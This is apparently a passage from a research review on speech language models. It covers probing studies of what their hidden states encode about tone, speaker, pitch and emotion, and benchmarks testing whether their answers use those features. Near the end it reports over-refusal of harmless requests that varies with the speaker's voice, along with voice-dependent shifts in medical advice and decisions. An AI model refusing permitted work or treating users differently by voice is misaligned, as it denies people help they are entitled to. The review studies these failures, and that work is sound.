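The gap between 78.7 and 19.7 percent is harder to interpret because the two numbers measure different tasks. The probe learned from thousands of labeled clips and had to choose one of seven styles. The model was not trained on those labels and answered in its own words. The keyword list has no category for "default" or "enunciated", yet the models scored up to 67 and 52 percent on these styles, so "neutral" presumably counted as correct for both. If so, a model that always answered "neutral" would get two of the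 seven styles right, or 28.6 percent. Qwen2-Audio and Chroma both scored lower than that, so 14.3 percent is the wrong baseline for the descriptions. The scoring also uses the first category in the list that matches, and "happy" comes before "laughing", so a reply of "happy, laughing" to a laughing clip counts as an error. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which reflects the low energy of the speech but also counts as wrong.

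A second measure does not depend on matching the right label. With t̂ as the predicted tone category, x as the sentence and e as the speaking style, the leakage ratio is

NMI(t̂,x) / (NMI(t̂,x) + NMI(t̂,e))

where NMI is mutual information rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A ratio near 1 means that the predicted tone depends mostly on the words, and a ratio near 0 that it depends mostly on the delivery. The ratio was .977 for Qwen2-Audio, .844 for Chroma and .272 for Qwen2.5-Omni. For "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" in all seven styles, including laughing. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers changed with the delivery, and it correctly called the whispered version "whispering".

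The ratio is biased toward the words because there are many more distinct sentences than styles. To correct for this, Koduru and colleagues grouped the sentences into seven clusters by vocabulary and recomputed the ratio, getting .787, .318 and .020. The order of the models is unchanged, but Chroma falls from well above one half to well below it, so their description of Chroma as content-driven depends on whether content is counted by sentence or by cluster. The clusters may bias the ratio against the words, since sentences with similar vocabulary can suggest different emotions.

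The prompt may also have inflated the measured influence of the words. The models were asked what the person is saying, so a reply may quote the sentence, and the keyword search could then find "happy" in the quotation. All three models gave a constant tone across styles for only seven sentences, including "Happy reading!" and "I am really, really happy." Koduru and colleagues take this as support for their measure, but quoted words would produce the same pattern.

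Even Qwen2-Audio's descriptions depend somewhat on delivery. A chi-squared test of independence between predicted tone and style gave a statistic of 208, compared with about 60 expected if the two were unrelated. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the statistic was 19,519.

### Speaker, emotion, pitch and loudness

Other features change with depth differently from speaking style. Billa probed Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio at four points for the speaker, the speaker's emotion and word identity. Random guessing would score .025 on LibriSpeech speakers, .011 on CREMA-D speakers, .167 on emotion and .02 on words.

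| Feature | Model | Encoder | Projector | Layer 16 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word (LibriSpeech) | Ultravox | .422 | .279 | .570 | .535 |
| | Qwen2-Audio | .270 | .242 | .506 | .471 |
| Speaker (LibriSpeech) | Ultravox | .721 | .605 | .628 | .556 |
| | Qwen2-Audio | .980 | .961 | .665 | .589 |
| Speaker (CREMA-D) | Ultravox | .508 | .196 | .204 | .137 |
| | Qwen2-Audio | .880 | .816 | .725 | .556 |
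| Emotion (CREMA-D) | Ultravox | .679 | .621 | .603 | .557 |
| | Qwen2-Audio | .866 | .874 | .880 | .877 |

Word accuracy almost doubles in both decoders, while speaker accuracy falls. Billa concludes that a decoder amplifies the text information it was trained on and leaves the rest largely unchanged. In Qwen2-Audio, this holds for emotion, where accuracy hardly changes between the projector and the last layer (.874 to .877), and for environmental sounds, such as those of animals and machines (.946 to .965). It does not hold for speakers. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on LibriSpeech speakers falls by 39 percent between the projector and the last layer, mostly in the first half of the decoder. Billa attributes this drop to Ultravox at one point, but the table shows that it belongs to Qwen2-Audio. Ultravox's corresponding losses are 8 percent on LibriSpeech and 30 percent on CREMA-D.

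Ultravox's largest loss of speaker identity on CREMA-D occurs earlier, in the projector (.508 to .196). Word accuracy also drops there, but then rises above its previous level. The decoder gets information about the spoken words only from the projector's output, so that output must still have contained the words in a form the probe could not read. The same may be true of speaker identity.

Billa used regression on 1,000 utterances to predict pitch and energy, the acoustic correlate of loudness. Energy remains easy to predict throughout the decoder: R² falls from .92 in the first layer to .86 in the last in Qwen2-Audio, and from .86 to .83 in Ultravox. Pitch declines more, from .63 to .48 in Qwen2-Audio and from .37 to .31 in Ultravox. Most of the difference between the two models is already present when the sound enters the decoder. Whisper's encoder, which Billa included for comparison,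 gives an R² of .67 for pitch at its last layer.

Intonation depends on change over time, so a single average pitch or loudness captures little of it. In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) altered recorded sentences so that one property, such as volume, increased or decreased as the person spoke. They cut each clip into 16 segments and gave the probe the average of each segment in order. The direction of change remained decodable up to the final layers for volume and background noise, but became less decodable with depth for some other properties. When asked whether the property increased or decreased, the best of five models was right only 51.8 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Loudness is thus another feature that can remain decodable even when the models' answers don't reflect it.

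### A decoder with no encoder

When a model has an encoder, probing its decoder cannot show which stage first made a feature decodable. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* by studying Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder. The model cuts the sound wave into slices of 40 milliseconds (640 air-pressure values) and turns each slice into a vector of 3,840 numbers with a single linear map. Its 48 decoder layers do all the remaining processing.

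They used 4,620 utterances from TIMIT, a corpus of read sentences with precise timings for every speech sound. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data, except in the speaker identification task. They also trained a probe on shuffled labels at each of the 49 points they examined. The scores in the table are R² for pitch and energy, accuracy for speaker identification, and macro-F1 for the other features, which gives every label equal weight, however rare.

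| Feature | Best layer | Best score | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | .93 | .24 |
| Energy | 5 | .94 | .03 |
| Speaker | 6 | .997 | .004 |
| Voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate) | 7 | .87 | .62 |
| Gender | 8 | .998 | .998 |
| Speech sound, 57 kinds | 11 | .65 | .08 |

Before the first decoder layer, a linear probe could not predict pitch (R² of −.02). This is expected because turning a sound wave upside down flips the sign of every linear function of it but leaves the pitch the same. Four layers later, pitch could be decoded almost perfectly, so a language model's own layers can extract pitch without an encoder.

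Decoding accuracy for speaker identity peaks at 99.7 percent, then falls to 1.6 percent by layer 24 and to about chance by the last layer. Gender remains decodable much longer. Rahul and colleagues report a score of .998 for both the best layer and the last one, but their summary says that scores stay near the peak without a break only from layer 1 to layer 33, so they must at least dip between layer 33 and the last layer. Dialect region was hard to decode at every layer, with a best macro-F1 of .25, compared with .035 for always naming the most common region and about .12 for guessing randomly among the eight regions. The low final score for energy may be weak evidence about depth, since the software normalizes the volume before the model receives the sound.

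Speech sounds fade almost as sharply as speaker identity, even though a model needs them to recognize words. Once it has recognized a word, it may no longer need to represent the sounds separately. The curve alone therefore cannot show whether the model has already used a fading feature or never needed it. Rahul and colleagues draw no conclusions about use. They describe their results as a map of where information is accessible and leave causal tests to future work.

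They also ran the base version of Gemma with no written prompt, so that a prompt could not affect the hidden states. The input therefore contained no question that required the model to keep speaker identity accessible, and the results might differ if a question about the speaker came before the recording.

### What reaches the answer position

The probes described so far mostly read the audio positions, but a model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens at that position in Qwen2-Audio, its predecessor Qwen-Audio, and DeSTA2, an earlier relative of DeSTA2.5-Audio. The prompts ended in phrases such as "The speaker's emotion is", so that the next word should be the answer. The study used 500 recordings for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender, the speaker's emotion, the language spoken and the kind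 of animal making a sound.

Their score I_ℓ for layer ℓ is the share of recordings for which the logit lens ranks the correct label above the other labels. They summarize where an attribute emerges by a weighted average of the layers,

ℓ* = Σ s_ℓ · ℓ / Σ s_ℓ, with s_ℓ = max(0, I_ℓ − 1.2/|Y|)

where |Y| is the number of labels. Layers that score less than 20 percent above chance thus count for nothing. In all three models, gender emerges earliest and emotion latest. In Qwen2-Audio, ℓ* is 24.4 for gender, 28.2 for animals, 28.6 for language and 29.9 for emotion, on a scale that ends at layer 32.

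The lens registers an attribute only once the answer position favors the right word, so these depths are compatible with probes detecting emotion at the projector. In Qwen2-Audio, emotion can be decoded from the start of the decoder, but the answer position favors the right word only near the decoder's end. Qwen2-Audio named the emotion correctly for 64 percent of the recordings, compared with 86 percent for gender.

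*AudioLens* also separates the recordings that a model answered correctly from those it answered incorrectly. The score generally rises with depth in the first group, while in the second it peaks in a middle layer and then drops. Part of this contrast is inevitable, because the lens gives the model's actual answer at the last layer, so the score must end at 100 percent for the first group and at zero for the second. The middle peak is more informative because it suggests that the lens gives the right label at some layers before giving another at later ones, although a few correct labels would appear in the middle layers by chance.

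The researchers also claim that attributes that emerge earlier are recognized more accurately. The correlation between ℓ* and accuracy was −.75 for DeSTA2, but for the other two models it was statistically significant only when the researchers left out gender. Each correlation uses at most 12 points (four attributes and three prompt formats), and attributes differ in difficulty, which could affect both depth and accuracy.

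In another experiment, they blocked the last position from receiving information directly from the audio positions. In most cases accuracy fell markedly, so the models had not gathered enough information at the earlier words of the prompt. A feature whose curve fades at the audio positions may still have reached the answer position, because each decoder layer can copy information from the previous layer's output at the audio positions. For example, a feature that is decodable at the audio positions in layer 6 can reach the answer position in layer 7, even if it is gone from the audio positions by layer 24.

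### Spoken words become text

The words become easier to read as text in deeper layers, while pitch and speaker identity fade. Billa applied the logit lens to Ultravox's audio positions and measured the share of the resulting tokens that occurred in the transcript. It was about 1 percent at layer 16, 15 percent at layer 24 and 34 percent at layer 31. For Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23 percent in layer 28, but that measurement covered all positions, not just the audio.

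A linear probe for characters, by contrast, recovered about half the characters in Qwen2-Audio's first decoder layer and 29 percent in the last. In Ultravox, it recovered only 3 percent in the first layer and 20 percent in the last. The input to Qwen2-Audio's decoder seems to be close to spelling, and later layers seem to move away from it, while in Ultravox the spelling becomes easier to read in later layers. In both models, energy and pitch become only slightly harder to read over the layers in which text appears, so the text is added to the acoustic information rather than replacing it.

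*Interleaved* models represent speech as discrete units and learn from sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence. They are trained only to predict the next unit or token, not to transcribe. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* applied the logit lens to a 3-billion-parameter interleaved model based on Llama 3.2. The lens mostly favored speech units in layers 0 to 2, text from there to about layer 25, and speech units again in the last few layers. After the spoken words "The capital of the United Kingdom is", it favored "London" in the middle layers.

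To find the cause, the researchers trained several versions of the model and counted how often the spoken word was among the lens's top ten candidates in any layer.

| Starting weights | Interleaved share of training data | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text | 1/3 | 48.8% |
| Trained on text | 2/3 | 49.1% |
| Trained on text | 5/6 | 2.7% |
| Trained on text | none (separate speech and text) | 3.8% |
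| Random | 1/3 | 2.2% |

The effect requires both a language model already trained on text and a moderate amount of interleaved data. All five versions have the same architecture, so the effect depends on training. Models in which more words were recoverable also tended to score higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge (a rank correlation of .70), but the researchers do not claim that one causes the other. They also did not test whether working in text makes a model worse at handling tone or voice. Unlike the speech LLMs discussed above, these models continue speech and do not follow instructions about it.

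### Differences between features, architectures and training

Coarse properties of a whole recording, such as gender, whispering or overall loudness, tend to stay readable into deeper layers than fine ones, such as the identity of one speaker among hundreds. The layer at which a feature is easiest to read varies more. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), probes of Whisper's encoder did best at layer 9 for gender, 13 for age and 17 for accent, but the order was different in two other speech encoders, HuBERT and wav2vec2. Probing only one layer can therefore make a feature look weaker than another simply because it peaks at a different layer.

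One result conflicts with the finding that coarse features persist into the late layers. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-Omni and another speech LLM, Kimi-Audio, for age, gender and emotion. Accuracy was high in decoder layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and ended near chance. Probes for what the speaker wanted done, such as switching on a light, suddenly improved at layer 7. They conclude that training centered on content suppresses information about the voice. However, Koduru and colleagues could still decode speaking style from the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni with 73.6 percent accuracy.

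Both teams averaged over the audio positions, so pooling does not explain the difference. The features and recordings differ, and whispering and laughing may be easier to detect than age. The amount of data used to train the probes may matter more. Yang, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 recordings per label, while Koduru and colleagues had several thousand clips in total. A probe trained on a few hundred examples with thousands of coordinates each can miss a direction that a larger sample would reveal. If that happened here, the features become weaker relative to everything else in the hidden states but do not disappear. Probing both sets of features with equally large samples would show whether sample size explains the difference.

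Models differ in how much speech information they keep at the projector, where sound enters the decoder. Speaker accuracy drops a lot across Ultravox's projector and only a little across Qwen2-Audio's. Peng and Nuchged found that prosody stays decodable through the projectors of three models with Whisper-derived encoders, but that Phi-4-Multimodal loses emotion at the projector when the words are held constant. The models in both comparisons differ in more than their projectors, so the encoders or the training data could also explain these differences.

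Because Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni have such similar encoders, Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference between them to Qwen2.5-Omni's training in generating speech, which they say encourages it to respond to tone. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the models also differ in their projectors, language models and training data. Chroma weakens the case further. It was also trained to generate speech, and even to clone voices, but it described the tone correctly in only 22.6 percent of clips, so such training is evidently not enough to make a model report how someone speaks.

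## Do the model's answers follow the speech features in its hidden states?

A model's answers only partly follow the speech features in its hidden states. When the words are emotionally neutral, speech LLMs name the speaker's emotion correctly more often than chance, but they are still usually wrong. When the words contradict the voice, most models answer from the words. A speaker's age, gender or accent can shift a model's advice or refusals even when nobody has asked about the speaker, so a feature with no visible effect on one kind of answer may affect another.

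One way to test whether the model's answers follow these speech features is to keep the words fixed and vary the delivery, as in CREMA-D and Expresso. Another is to have speakers say something false about their own voices, such as an elderly speaker claiming to be a child, and check whether the model's answer follows the words or the voice.

### Neutral words, sarcasm and laughter

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark called LISTEN, with 7,939 multiple-choice questions about speakers' emotions. It has four conditions:

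- neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions (3,428 questions, from CREMA-D and four other acted corpora)
- speech in which words and voice express the same emotion (3,155)
- sarcastic lines from television, in which they conflict (381)
- sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs (975)

Where there were words, the models received the transcript, the audio or both.

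To allow for models that answer "neutral" to almost everything, Chen and colleagues computed a baseline for each model,

E[Acc] = Σ_i p_i q_i

where p_i is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and q_i is the share of clips with that label. This is the accuracy one would expect after shuffling the model's answers among the clips. The table gives accuracy in percent, with this baseline in parentheses.

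| | Neutral words, audio | Neutral words, audio and transcript | Sarcasm, audio | No words, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 (12.8) | 41.7 (12.9) | 36.9 (22.5) | 15.7 (9.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 (10.7) | 24.6 (11.0) | 35.8 (15.5) | 18.0 (12.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 (10.9) | 19.8 (11.8) | 38.5 (29.5) | 22.7 (11.4) |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 (11.3) | 25.3 (11.8) | 37.4 (26.7) | 21.0 (12.6) |
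| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 (11.5) | 15.2 (12.1) | 36.0 (31.0) | 22.7 (11.5) |
| Always the most common label | 16.9 | 16.9 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

On the neutral sentences, which are the cleanest test, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 34.0 percent of the time. That is three times its baseline, so the delivery clearly affects its answers, but it still got most of them wrong. Adding a transcript lowered its accuracy to 19.8 percent, even though the audio already contained the same words. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript.

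On sarcasm and wordless sounds, no model did better from audio than always giving the most common label. The sarcasm scores are also imprecise, with standard errors of at least 2.5 percentage points, because each is based on at most 381 questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on the words than on how they are spoken. The models' high scores on neutral transcripts, up to 96.6 percent, are weak evidence for this, because the correct answer there is always "neutral". The condition in which words and voice agree is more informative, because the correct label is the same for every kind of input. In that condition, replacing the transcript with the recording changed accuracy by between −5.9 and +5.0 points, so the voice added little to what the words conveyed.

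LISTEN does not examine hidden states, so a wrong answer could mean that the model never encoded the emotion. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Koduru and colleagues decoded speaking style from its last layer.

### Choosing a reply that suits the voice

A voice assistant rarely has to name an emotion, but it should reply differently to an angry customer than to a sad one. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether models can tell which reply fits. They were interested in using models to judge other voice assistants automatically. Each test item has one sentence spoken in two ways, along with two replies, one suited to each delivery.

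In the pairwise test, the judge receives one recording and picks the better reply. A judge that ignores the voice will pick the same reply for both recordings and be right exactly half the time. In the matching test, the judge receives both recordings and matches each reply to its recording, and chance is again 50 percent. The scores below come from 189 sentences in synthetic speech, with an instruction to focus on emotion and prosody.

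| Judge | Pairwise | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1% | 54.1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 48.7% | 49.2% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 47.9% | 46.1% |

Gemini-3-Pro can evidently distinguish the deliveries, but it often fails to use the difference when it has only one recording. Some of the gap is expected, because two recordings provide more evidence than one. If the evidence from each recording follows a bell curve, an unbiased judge that scores 91 percent on matching should score about 83 percent on the pairwise test. The rest of the gap could come from a preference for one of the replies regardless of delivery, which would lower pairwise accuracy but cancel out in matching.

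The smaller models that researchers have probed show no such gap because they score near chance in both formats, so their failure may have a different cause from Gemini's.

The pairwise test is also hard for people. Seven students scored between 54 and 72 percent, about the same as Gemini-3-Pro. People and models differed more clearly on a second task, which used conversations of about ten turns where the right reply depended on when the user became frustrated and why. People scored 88 to 94 percent, while the 11 models scored between 48 and 55 percent on the pairwise test, even when instructed to track changes in the user's emotion.

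To locate the failures, Miller and colleagues also asked each judge what emotion the user expressed in every item and which reply was better once the emotion was given in writing. On single sentences, Gemini-3-Pro still chose the wrong reply to the original question in 26 percent of the cases where it had answered both of these questions correctly. This utilization gap can be observed without a probe. The rate for DeSTA2.5-Audio was 51 percent, about what random guessing would produce. Each model's pattern of successes and failures was very similar when the analysis was repeated with human recordings.

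In *AudioJudge*, Manakul and colleagues (2026) combined several audio judges and obtained a rank correlation of up to .91 with human preferences. That finding is compatible with these results because they were ranking whole systems, which averages over many judgments, and their judges also assessed wording and speech quality. A judge can rank systems well without responding reliably to the tone of a single recording.

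### When speakers misdescribe their own voices

Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, built VoxParadox, a benchmark of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each of ten tasks. In every recording, the spoken words assert a false label, and the answer options include both that label and the true one.

GPT-4o wrote the scripts, and speech synthesis controlled the voices. For gender, a male voice might say, "Being female, I feel empowered". For pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, each test clip joins an original recording with a lower and a higher version, both made by signal processing, in random order. The model has to identify the order, for example low-high-medium. For speaker counting, two people might agree that there are three of them. A speech recognizer checked that each clip contained exactly the intended words, and an emotion classifier removed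 clips whose emotion was unclear.

They measured how often each model chose the true label and how often it chose the asserted one. On average, 12 models chose the true label 15.3 percent of the time and the asserted one 64.3 percent. GPT-4o Audio had the largest difference, at 8.6 and 81.6 percent. Assuming two options for gender and four for every other task, as in the published examples, choosing at random would give 27.5 percent on both measures. Most models therefore chose the true label much less often than chance, which would be very unlikely if they couldn't detect the feature and chose at random.

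Audio Flamingo 2 is the only model that scored above chance, at 30.9 percent. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because its encoder learned to match audio with descriptions instead of transcribing it. However, its overall score is above chance only because it got 99 percent on gender. It averaged 23.3 percent on the other nine tasks, slightly below chance.

In a check on 200 of the clips, human answers matched the true label 80.9 percent of the time. Agreement was much weaker on some tasks, such as emotion, where the majority answer was correct for only 60 percent of clips. Some of the models' apparent errors on emotion may therefore reflect unconvincing synthetic speech. It is also less clear which answer counts as following the words in the four comparison tasks. In the published example, the speaker claims to have a high pitch, but no option describes a voice that stays high throughout.

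### Playing the recordings backward

Reversing a recording makes the words unintelligible but preserves the average pitch, the volume and much of the character of the voice. Pang and colleagues reversed all the clips and, for tasks where order matters, also reversed the answers.

| Model | True label, normal | True label, reversed | Asserted label, normal | Asserted label, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
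| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.4% | 38.8% | 68.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.9% | 35.0% | 70.3% | 23.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.0% | 41.2% | 69.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.6% | 43.9% | 81.6% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 39.9% | 60.5% | 21.0% |

The models choose the asserted label less often, at about the rate of chance, as they should if they had been getting it from the words. The rise in correct answers is harder to interpret, because replacing misled answers with random ones would also raise accuracy. That would account for about ten of the 21 points Audio Flamingo 3 gained. The remaining 11 points above chance are the evidence that it can answer from the sound.

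Reversed emotion clips may be easier to recognize because of how Pang and colleagues selected the clips. They had an emotion classifier judge reversed versions, so that the words wouldn't influence it, and kept only the clips it classified correctly. This doesn't affect the other nine tasks.

The reversed clips show that a model's answers can reflect a speech feature in one condition and not in another. Audio Flamingo 3's answers seem to depend very little on the voice when clips play normally, but the sound measurably influences them when reversal removes the words.

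### What the VoxParadox probes could have learned

To see whether the features were missing from the hidden states or present but unused, Pang and colleagues probed every second layer of Audio Flamingo 3. For each task, they averaged the hidden states over time, trained a small three-layer network on 90 percent of the 200 clips and tested it on the rest, repeating this for ten different splits. The probes were generally far more accurate than the model's answers. For the comparisons of pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, probe accuracy tended to peak in early or middle encoder layers and often dropped where the sound enters the decoder.

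But the words in VoxParadox are always wrong, so they can be used to predict the correct answer. If every speaker who claims to be female is male, a probe can predict gender perfectly by detecting the claim and giving the opposite answer. The probe can learn this rule because it is trained on the correct labels. Without those labels, the model has no basis for treating every claim as false. This problem affects some tasks more than others.

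| Task | Audio Flamingo 3 correct | Human answers correct | Could a probe get the label without the voice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 16.0% | 100% | yes, by inverting the claim |
| Emotion | 24.5% | 60.9% | yes, because the labels form two opposed pairs (happy/sad and angry/neutral) |
| Intonation | 34.0% | 56.2% | yes, if the labels are only "rising" and "falling", as in the script prompts |
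| Age | 10.0% | 61.1% | probably, since the script prompts list only "young" and "old" |
| Pitch, volume, speed, vocal range | 9.5–11.5% | 68.8–92.3% | no, because the three versions have the same words in random order |
| Speaker identity | 23.5% | 66.7% | partly, because the claim rules out one option |
| Speaker count | 22.5% | 96.9% | yes, by counting turns, because every speaker has exactly one |

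Counting turns may also explain why Step-Audio-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 92 percent on speaker counting but averaged below 25 percent overall. A model can count turns from the words and pauses without comparing voices.

The additional probes in the appendices don't resolve the problem. Pang and colleagues found nearly the same curves with linear probes and five-layer networks, and a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy in Qwen2-Audio as well, so the result does not depend on one type of probe or one model. But these checks all use the VoxParadox recordings, and a linear probe can invert a claim as easily as a larger one. For speaker identity, probe accuracy rises in the deeper decoder layers, where words also become easier to read, so the probe may be using the words there too.

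Pang and colleagues also repeated the probing on tasks derived from VoxCeleb2, a corpus of natural speech, with 2,000 examples per task. Because natural speakers don't systematically misdescribe their voices, a probe could not succeed there by inverting their claims. The probes still outperformed the model on many tasks, so inverted claims cannot explain the whole gap.

The check has weaknesses. The results appear only as curves, and no separation of speakers between training and test clips is described, so the probes may rely on recognizing individual speakers. Audio Flamingo 3's encoder was also trained on a collection that includes VoxCeleb2 recordings. The evidence for gender is stronger in another model. Rahul and colleagues decoded gender almost perfectly from Gemma for speakers who were not in the probe's training data. A direct test for VoxParadox would be to train the probes on natural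 speech, where they could not learn to invert the claims, and then apply them to the misleading clips.

### A trained probe against a prompted model

Even with perfect recordings, the comparison would favor the probe because the probe is trained on the labels, while the model is only prompted. Koduru and colleagues' test of tone descriptions favored the probe for the same reason. The model must also answer in a form that the scoring software recognizes.

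Some scores are so low that the format must be responsible. SALMONN, another speech LLM, scored zero on six VoxParadox tasks, and Pang and colleagues attribute its low overall scores to replies that the software could not parse. In *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025), the audio version of GPT-4o-mini scored 0 percent on identifying speakers' gender, where guessing would score about 50 percent. That looks more like a refusal to answer than an inability to hear the difference.

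Answers also depend on the prompt. Telling Gemini-3-Pro to focus on emotion and prosody raised its pairwise accuracy in Miller and colleagues' test from 55.2 to 65.3 percent. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) tested prompts that contained a wrong reference label. When Audio Flamingo 3 had to identify the language of a recording, it followed the wrong label in 7 to 89 percent of cases, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt. Performance also varies with the kind of judgment. In *SpeakerSleuth* (2026), models were much better at comparing and ranking versions of a voice than at noticing that a speaker's voice had changed during a dialogue.

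A model's fixed preference for one answer can also hide a feature's influence. Suppose a model gives the answer "female" a probability of 90 percent for every woman and 60 percent for every man. It will always answer "female" and be right half the time if half the speakers are women, even though its probabilities separate the voices perfectly. A probe trained on the same model would score 100 percent. Comparing the answer probabilities across recordings, for example with AUC, would show that the voice affects the output. Researchers could also give the model labeled examples, as they do for the probe. Fine-tuning is the fullest way to do this, and Pang and colleagues found that it greatly improved the answers.

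Asking the same model two questions, instead of using a probe, also makes the comparison fairer. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) asked eight speech LLMs to identify the speaker's gender. On average, the models were right for 95.2 percent of female speakers and 83.2 percent of male speakers. In another task, the models had to choose the answer that suited the speaker's voice, such as a men's or a women's razor. The prompt explicitly told them to use the voice.

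| | Female speakers | Male speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the gender | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| Choosing a product | 66.4% | 51.1% |
| Choosing health information | 82.6% | 31.9% |

A model that did not use the voice would average at most 50 percent accuracy across the two groups. The models averaged 58.8 percent for products and 57.3 percent for health. Given only the transcript, they chose the female option for health questions 77.9 percent of the time, so most of the apparent success with female speakers comes from a tendency unrelated to their voices. When Ambilduke and colleagues stated the gender in writing, accuracy was close to 100 percent, so the models can use the information when it is given as text.

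Comparing two scores from prompted answers gives better evidence of a utilization gap than a probe alone. The gap is only partial, because the models chose the female health answer at least 14.5 points more often for female voices than for male voices, and the female product at least 17.5 points more often. The voices were synthetic, and averages over eight models can hide large differences between the models.

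### Effects on answers to other questions

The tasks so far called for information about the speaker. Other researchers have asked models for something unrelated to the speaker's voice, such as medical advice, and tested whether the answer changes when the voice does. If it does, the model is using some property of the voice for that answer, even if it cannot identify the property.

A speaker's accent can affect a model's replies even when the model rarely identifies the accent correctly. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) gave three speech LLMs the same questions in six English accents. When asked to name the accent, the models were right 19.4 percent of the time, barely above the 16.7 percent expected from guessing, and 95 percent of their answers were "Mainstream US English". Yet 18 human raters who saw only the written replies judged the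 replies to speakers with Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than the replies to speakers with US accents. A language model also scored helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the averages ranged from 3.15 for Eastern European women to 3.62 for southern British women. The less helpful replies were still polite but less specific.

Accent had no statistically significant overall effect on the five-point scores (p = .33), so the evidence for the finding comes from the human rankings and direct comparisons between replies. The study also used only one speaker for each combination of accent and gender. The difference could come from those particular voices, or from flaws in the cloned speech, rather than the accents.

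A model's medical advice can change with how old the patient sounds. Tam and Chen had 36 synthetic voices read the same 170 clinical cases to six models and asked whether the patient needed surgery. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended it in 85.3 percent of cases for young voices and 73.5 percent for old ones. DeSTA2.5-Audio had the largest gender difference, recommending surgery 8 to 10 percentage points more often for male voices (the paper's text and table give different figures). When the models had to name a likely disease before deciding, the gender differences were no longer significant, but five of the six models still treated young and old voices differently.

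Misheard words could account for some of the age difference. A speech recognizer made more errors on the old voices (8.9 percent of words, against 6.1 percent), and small errors changed the advice greatly. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6 percent of cases when given the original text, but in only 14.8 percent when given an automatic transcript of the recordings. The 11.8-point difference between age groups could therefore arise without the model using age.

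The speaker's emotion had little effect on how often most models recommended surgery. Tam and Chen warn against treating this as fairness, because five of the six models identified the speaker's expression in no more than 17 percent of clips. The sixth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, did so in 40.5 percent, and the rate at which it recommended surgery ranged from 84.7 percent for happy voices to 92.5 percent for sad ones.

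Refusals also vary with the voice. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often models refuse harmless requests that seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8 percent of them in a male voice and 41.8 percent in a female voice. MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1 percent for the male voice and 41.7 percent for the female. Changing the emotion from neutral to happy lowered Qwen3-Omni's refusal rate to 44.5 percent but raised Gemini 2.5's from 65.8 to 68.5 percent.

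In *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about job interviews, awards and task assignments. Their unfairness score averages the absolute difference between groups over individual cases. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the share of cases in which the decision changes. Qwen2.5-Omni's scores averaged .198 for age, .172 for gender and .047 for accent. Changes in opposite directions add up instead of canceling out, so a score of .198 does not mean that one age group had a 20-point advantage. Any two voices might also produce some different decisions, so measuring how much of the score is due to age would require comparing voices within the same age group.

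Ambilduke and colleagues separated the effect of the voice from that of the words by giving the models either a recording or its transcript. They asked the models to choose the most suitable continuation of what the speaker had said, without mentioning age or gender. Compared with transcripts, recordings of elderly speakers increased stereotyped choices by 4 points on average, and recordings of female speakers increased them by 2.1 points. Stating the speaker's age in the written prompt raised stereotyped choices for elderly speakers by 20.1 points. Qwen3-Omni correctly classified 88.1 percent of elderly speakers, but its choices were almost evenly balanced until the prompt stated their age. Whether a model can name a feature such as age or accent therefore does not establish whether that feature influences its other answers.

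This is why the definition of use refers to a specified output. A claim about use also has to specify the feature. Changing the speaker does not isolate one feature, because two speakers differ in pitch, pace, clarity and recording quality at once. To identify which of these affects an answer, researchers have to change one and keep the rest fixed, either in the recording or in the model's hidden states.

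## Does erasing a speech feature change the answer?

Erasing pitch and loudness from a speech LLM's hidden states changes its answers, but not in the pattern one would expect if the model used them to judge emotion. In the main experiment of this kind, Billa found that the erasure lowered Ultravox's score by 3 percentage points on recognizing emotions and by 13 on identifying the topic of a news item read by a speech synthesizer, where the voice is irrelevant. Interpreting these numbers requires knowing what the erasure removed and what else it damaged.

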